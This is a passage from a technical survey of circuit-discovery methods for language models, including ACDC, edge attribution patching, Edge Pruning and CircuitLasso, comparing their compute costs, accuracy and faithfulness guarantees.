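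ACDC tests removals one at a time, which takes about 32,000 forward passes per prompt on GPT-2 Small. It applies its threshold separately to the extra damage from each removal, so many small losses can add up. The final circuit may therefore fail an overall faithfulness check, and a circuit that fails has none of the four grades of minimality.

Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) gives every connection an adjustable gate and trains the gates by gradient descent, with a forward and a backward pass in each step. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Edge Pruning has scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. The method does not guarantee that the circuits it finds are minimal in any sense.

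Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every connection at once:

estimated effect = (altered activation − original activation) × gradient.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the activation. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Together, these passes take about as much compute as four forward passes per pair of prompts, compared with 32,000 for ACDC.

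EAP's estimate can be badly wrong when the response is not linear. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(z), and patching raises z from −1 to 3. The output rises from 0 to 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP-IG, a version that uses integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. The gradient is 1 between 0 and 3, which is three quarters of the distance, so with enough points the estimate approaches the correct value, 4 × ¾ = 3. Each extra point requires another forward and backward pass.

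Both versions rank the connections, and the researcher decides how many to keep. The resulting circuit may not be sufficient, let alone minimal, but the binary search described earlier can use this ranking to find a quasi-minimal circuit. On GPT-2 Small, EAP and the search together would take the equivalent of about 19 forward passes per prompt, far fewer than ACDC requires.

### Regression instead of intervention

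Yin and colleagues published CircuitLasso in June 2026. It runs the model once on each prompt, records the activations, and never patches anything. It then tries to predict each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components. If X contains the recorded activations and A the weights, it minimises

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

The first term measures the prediction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The nonzero weights are the circuit's connections.

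On one NVIDIA A100 GPU, CircuitLasso took an average of 16 seconds per task, compared with 34 for EAP and 49 for EAP-IG. The 17 tasks came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, most of them built to contain a known circuit. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso made slightly fewer errors but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

The paper describes CircuitLasso's accuracy as comparable to that of EAP-IG, which is true, but EAP-IG is itself inaccurate on the 16 synthetic tasks. The correct circuits have an average of 3.3 edges, so a program that returned no edges would make an average of 3.3 errors, counting both missed and spurious edges. EAP made an average of 3.1 errors, CircuitLasso 2.4 and EAP-IG 2.2. CircuitLasso missed more than half of the correct edges. Its speed makes it useful for suggesting connections to test, but its output needs a separate faithfulness check.

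CircuitLasso's speed advantage also depends on how finely one divides the model, because the computation needed for the regression grows with the square of the number of locations. Yin and colleagues derive a condition under which CircuitLasso should need less computation than EAP-IG. With a solution accuracy of 0.01, the condition holds on GPT-2 Small for prompts longer than about 3 tokens (words or parts of words) if each layer has one location for all its attention heads and one for its multilayer perceptron. If each of the 144 heads has its own location, the prompt must have at least 140 tokens, far more than the prompts for the name task have. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these thresholds are only rough.

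CircuitLasso is mainly meant for components that people can interpret more easily than neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features. In Yin and colleagues' example, GPT-2 Small has 32,768 such features per layer, which allows more than a billion connections between each pair of adjacent layers. Testing these one by one is impractical. The regression also needs a weight for every pair, but it can fit them all without running the model again.

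The largest model in the CircuitLasso experiments is Gemma-2-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters. On this model, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT, a method based on interventions, took 908. Both times are for choosing the features at one layer that best predict a person's profession from a biography, not for finding a whole circuit. They also exclude interpreting the features by hand.

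Because CircuitLasso only observes the model, it can mistake correlation for influence. In GPT-2 Small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self", a link the researchers call spurious. It also returns one circuit for a whole task, whereas the attribution graphs Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025 each trace a single prompt.

### Guarantees and times side by side

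In the table, "none" means that the method does not guarantee faithfulness or any grade of minimality. Where there is no time in seconds, the last column gives the number or type of passes.

| Method | Guarantee | Largest model | Cost of one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified input region (Hadad and colleagues) | Output stays within tolerance near given inputs | Traffic-sign network, about 273,000 parameters | 180 to 2,971 s |
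| Certified patching region (Hadad and colleagues) | Output stays within tolerance for nearby replacement values | The same | 176 to 5,409 s |
| VeriX+ | Decision stays the same near the input; subset-minimal | Small image networks and transformers | 28 to 378 s |
| Additive-model algorithm (Bassan and colleagues) | Decision stays the same near the input; smallest | One small network per feature | 36 to 318 s |
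| Certified Circuits | Search still selects each component in most samples after up to r changes to the examples | GPT-2 Small | 2.4 s on ResNet-101 |
| ACDC | None | GPT-2 Small | About 32,000 forward passes per prompt |
| Edge Pruning | None | CodeLlama-13B | A forward and a backward pass per training step |
| EAP | None | InterpBench transformers | 34 s |
| EAP-IG | None | GPT-2 Small | 49 s on InterpBench |
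| CircuitLasso | None | Gemma-2-9B, one layer | 107 s; 16 s on InterpBench |

The rows are not directly comparable because the results are of different kinds. The CIFAR-10 result, which took 2,971 seconds, is a proof about every image in three small regions, whereas the Gemma-2-9B result, which took 107 seconds, is a list of 59 features to inspect. What counts as a component also varies, from one of TaxiNet's eight filters to one of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 connections, and the hardware ranges from a desktop CPU to a data-centre graphics processor.

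The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. A verifier's running time depends on how many neurons can switch between on and off within the input region being verified, so the same network can be easy to certify near one image and hard near another. EAP's running time depends mostly on the size of the model and the length of the prompts. Dividing the times in the table by the number of parameters would therefore not make the methods comparable.

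A fair comparison would run all the circuit methods on the same network, with the same components and inputs, and then check every resulting circuit with a verifier. For now, the network would have to be about as small as those Hadad and colleagues used, so the comparison would not show how the approximate methods compare on the large models they were designed for.
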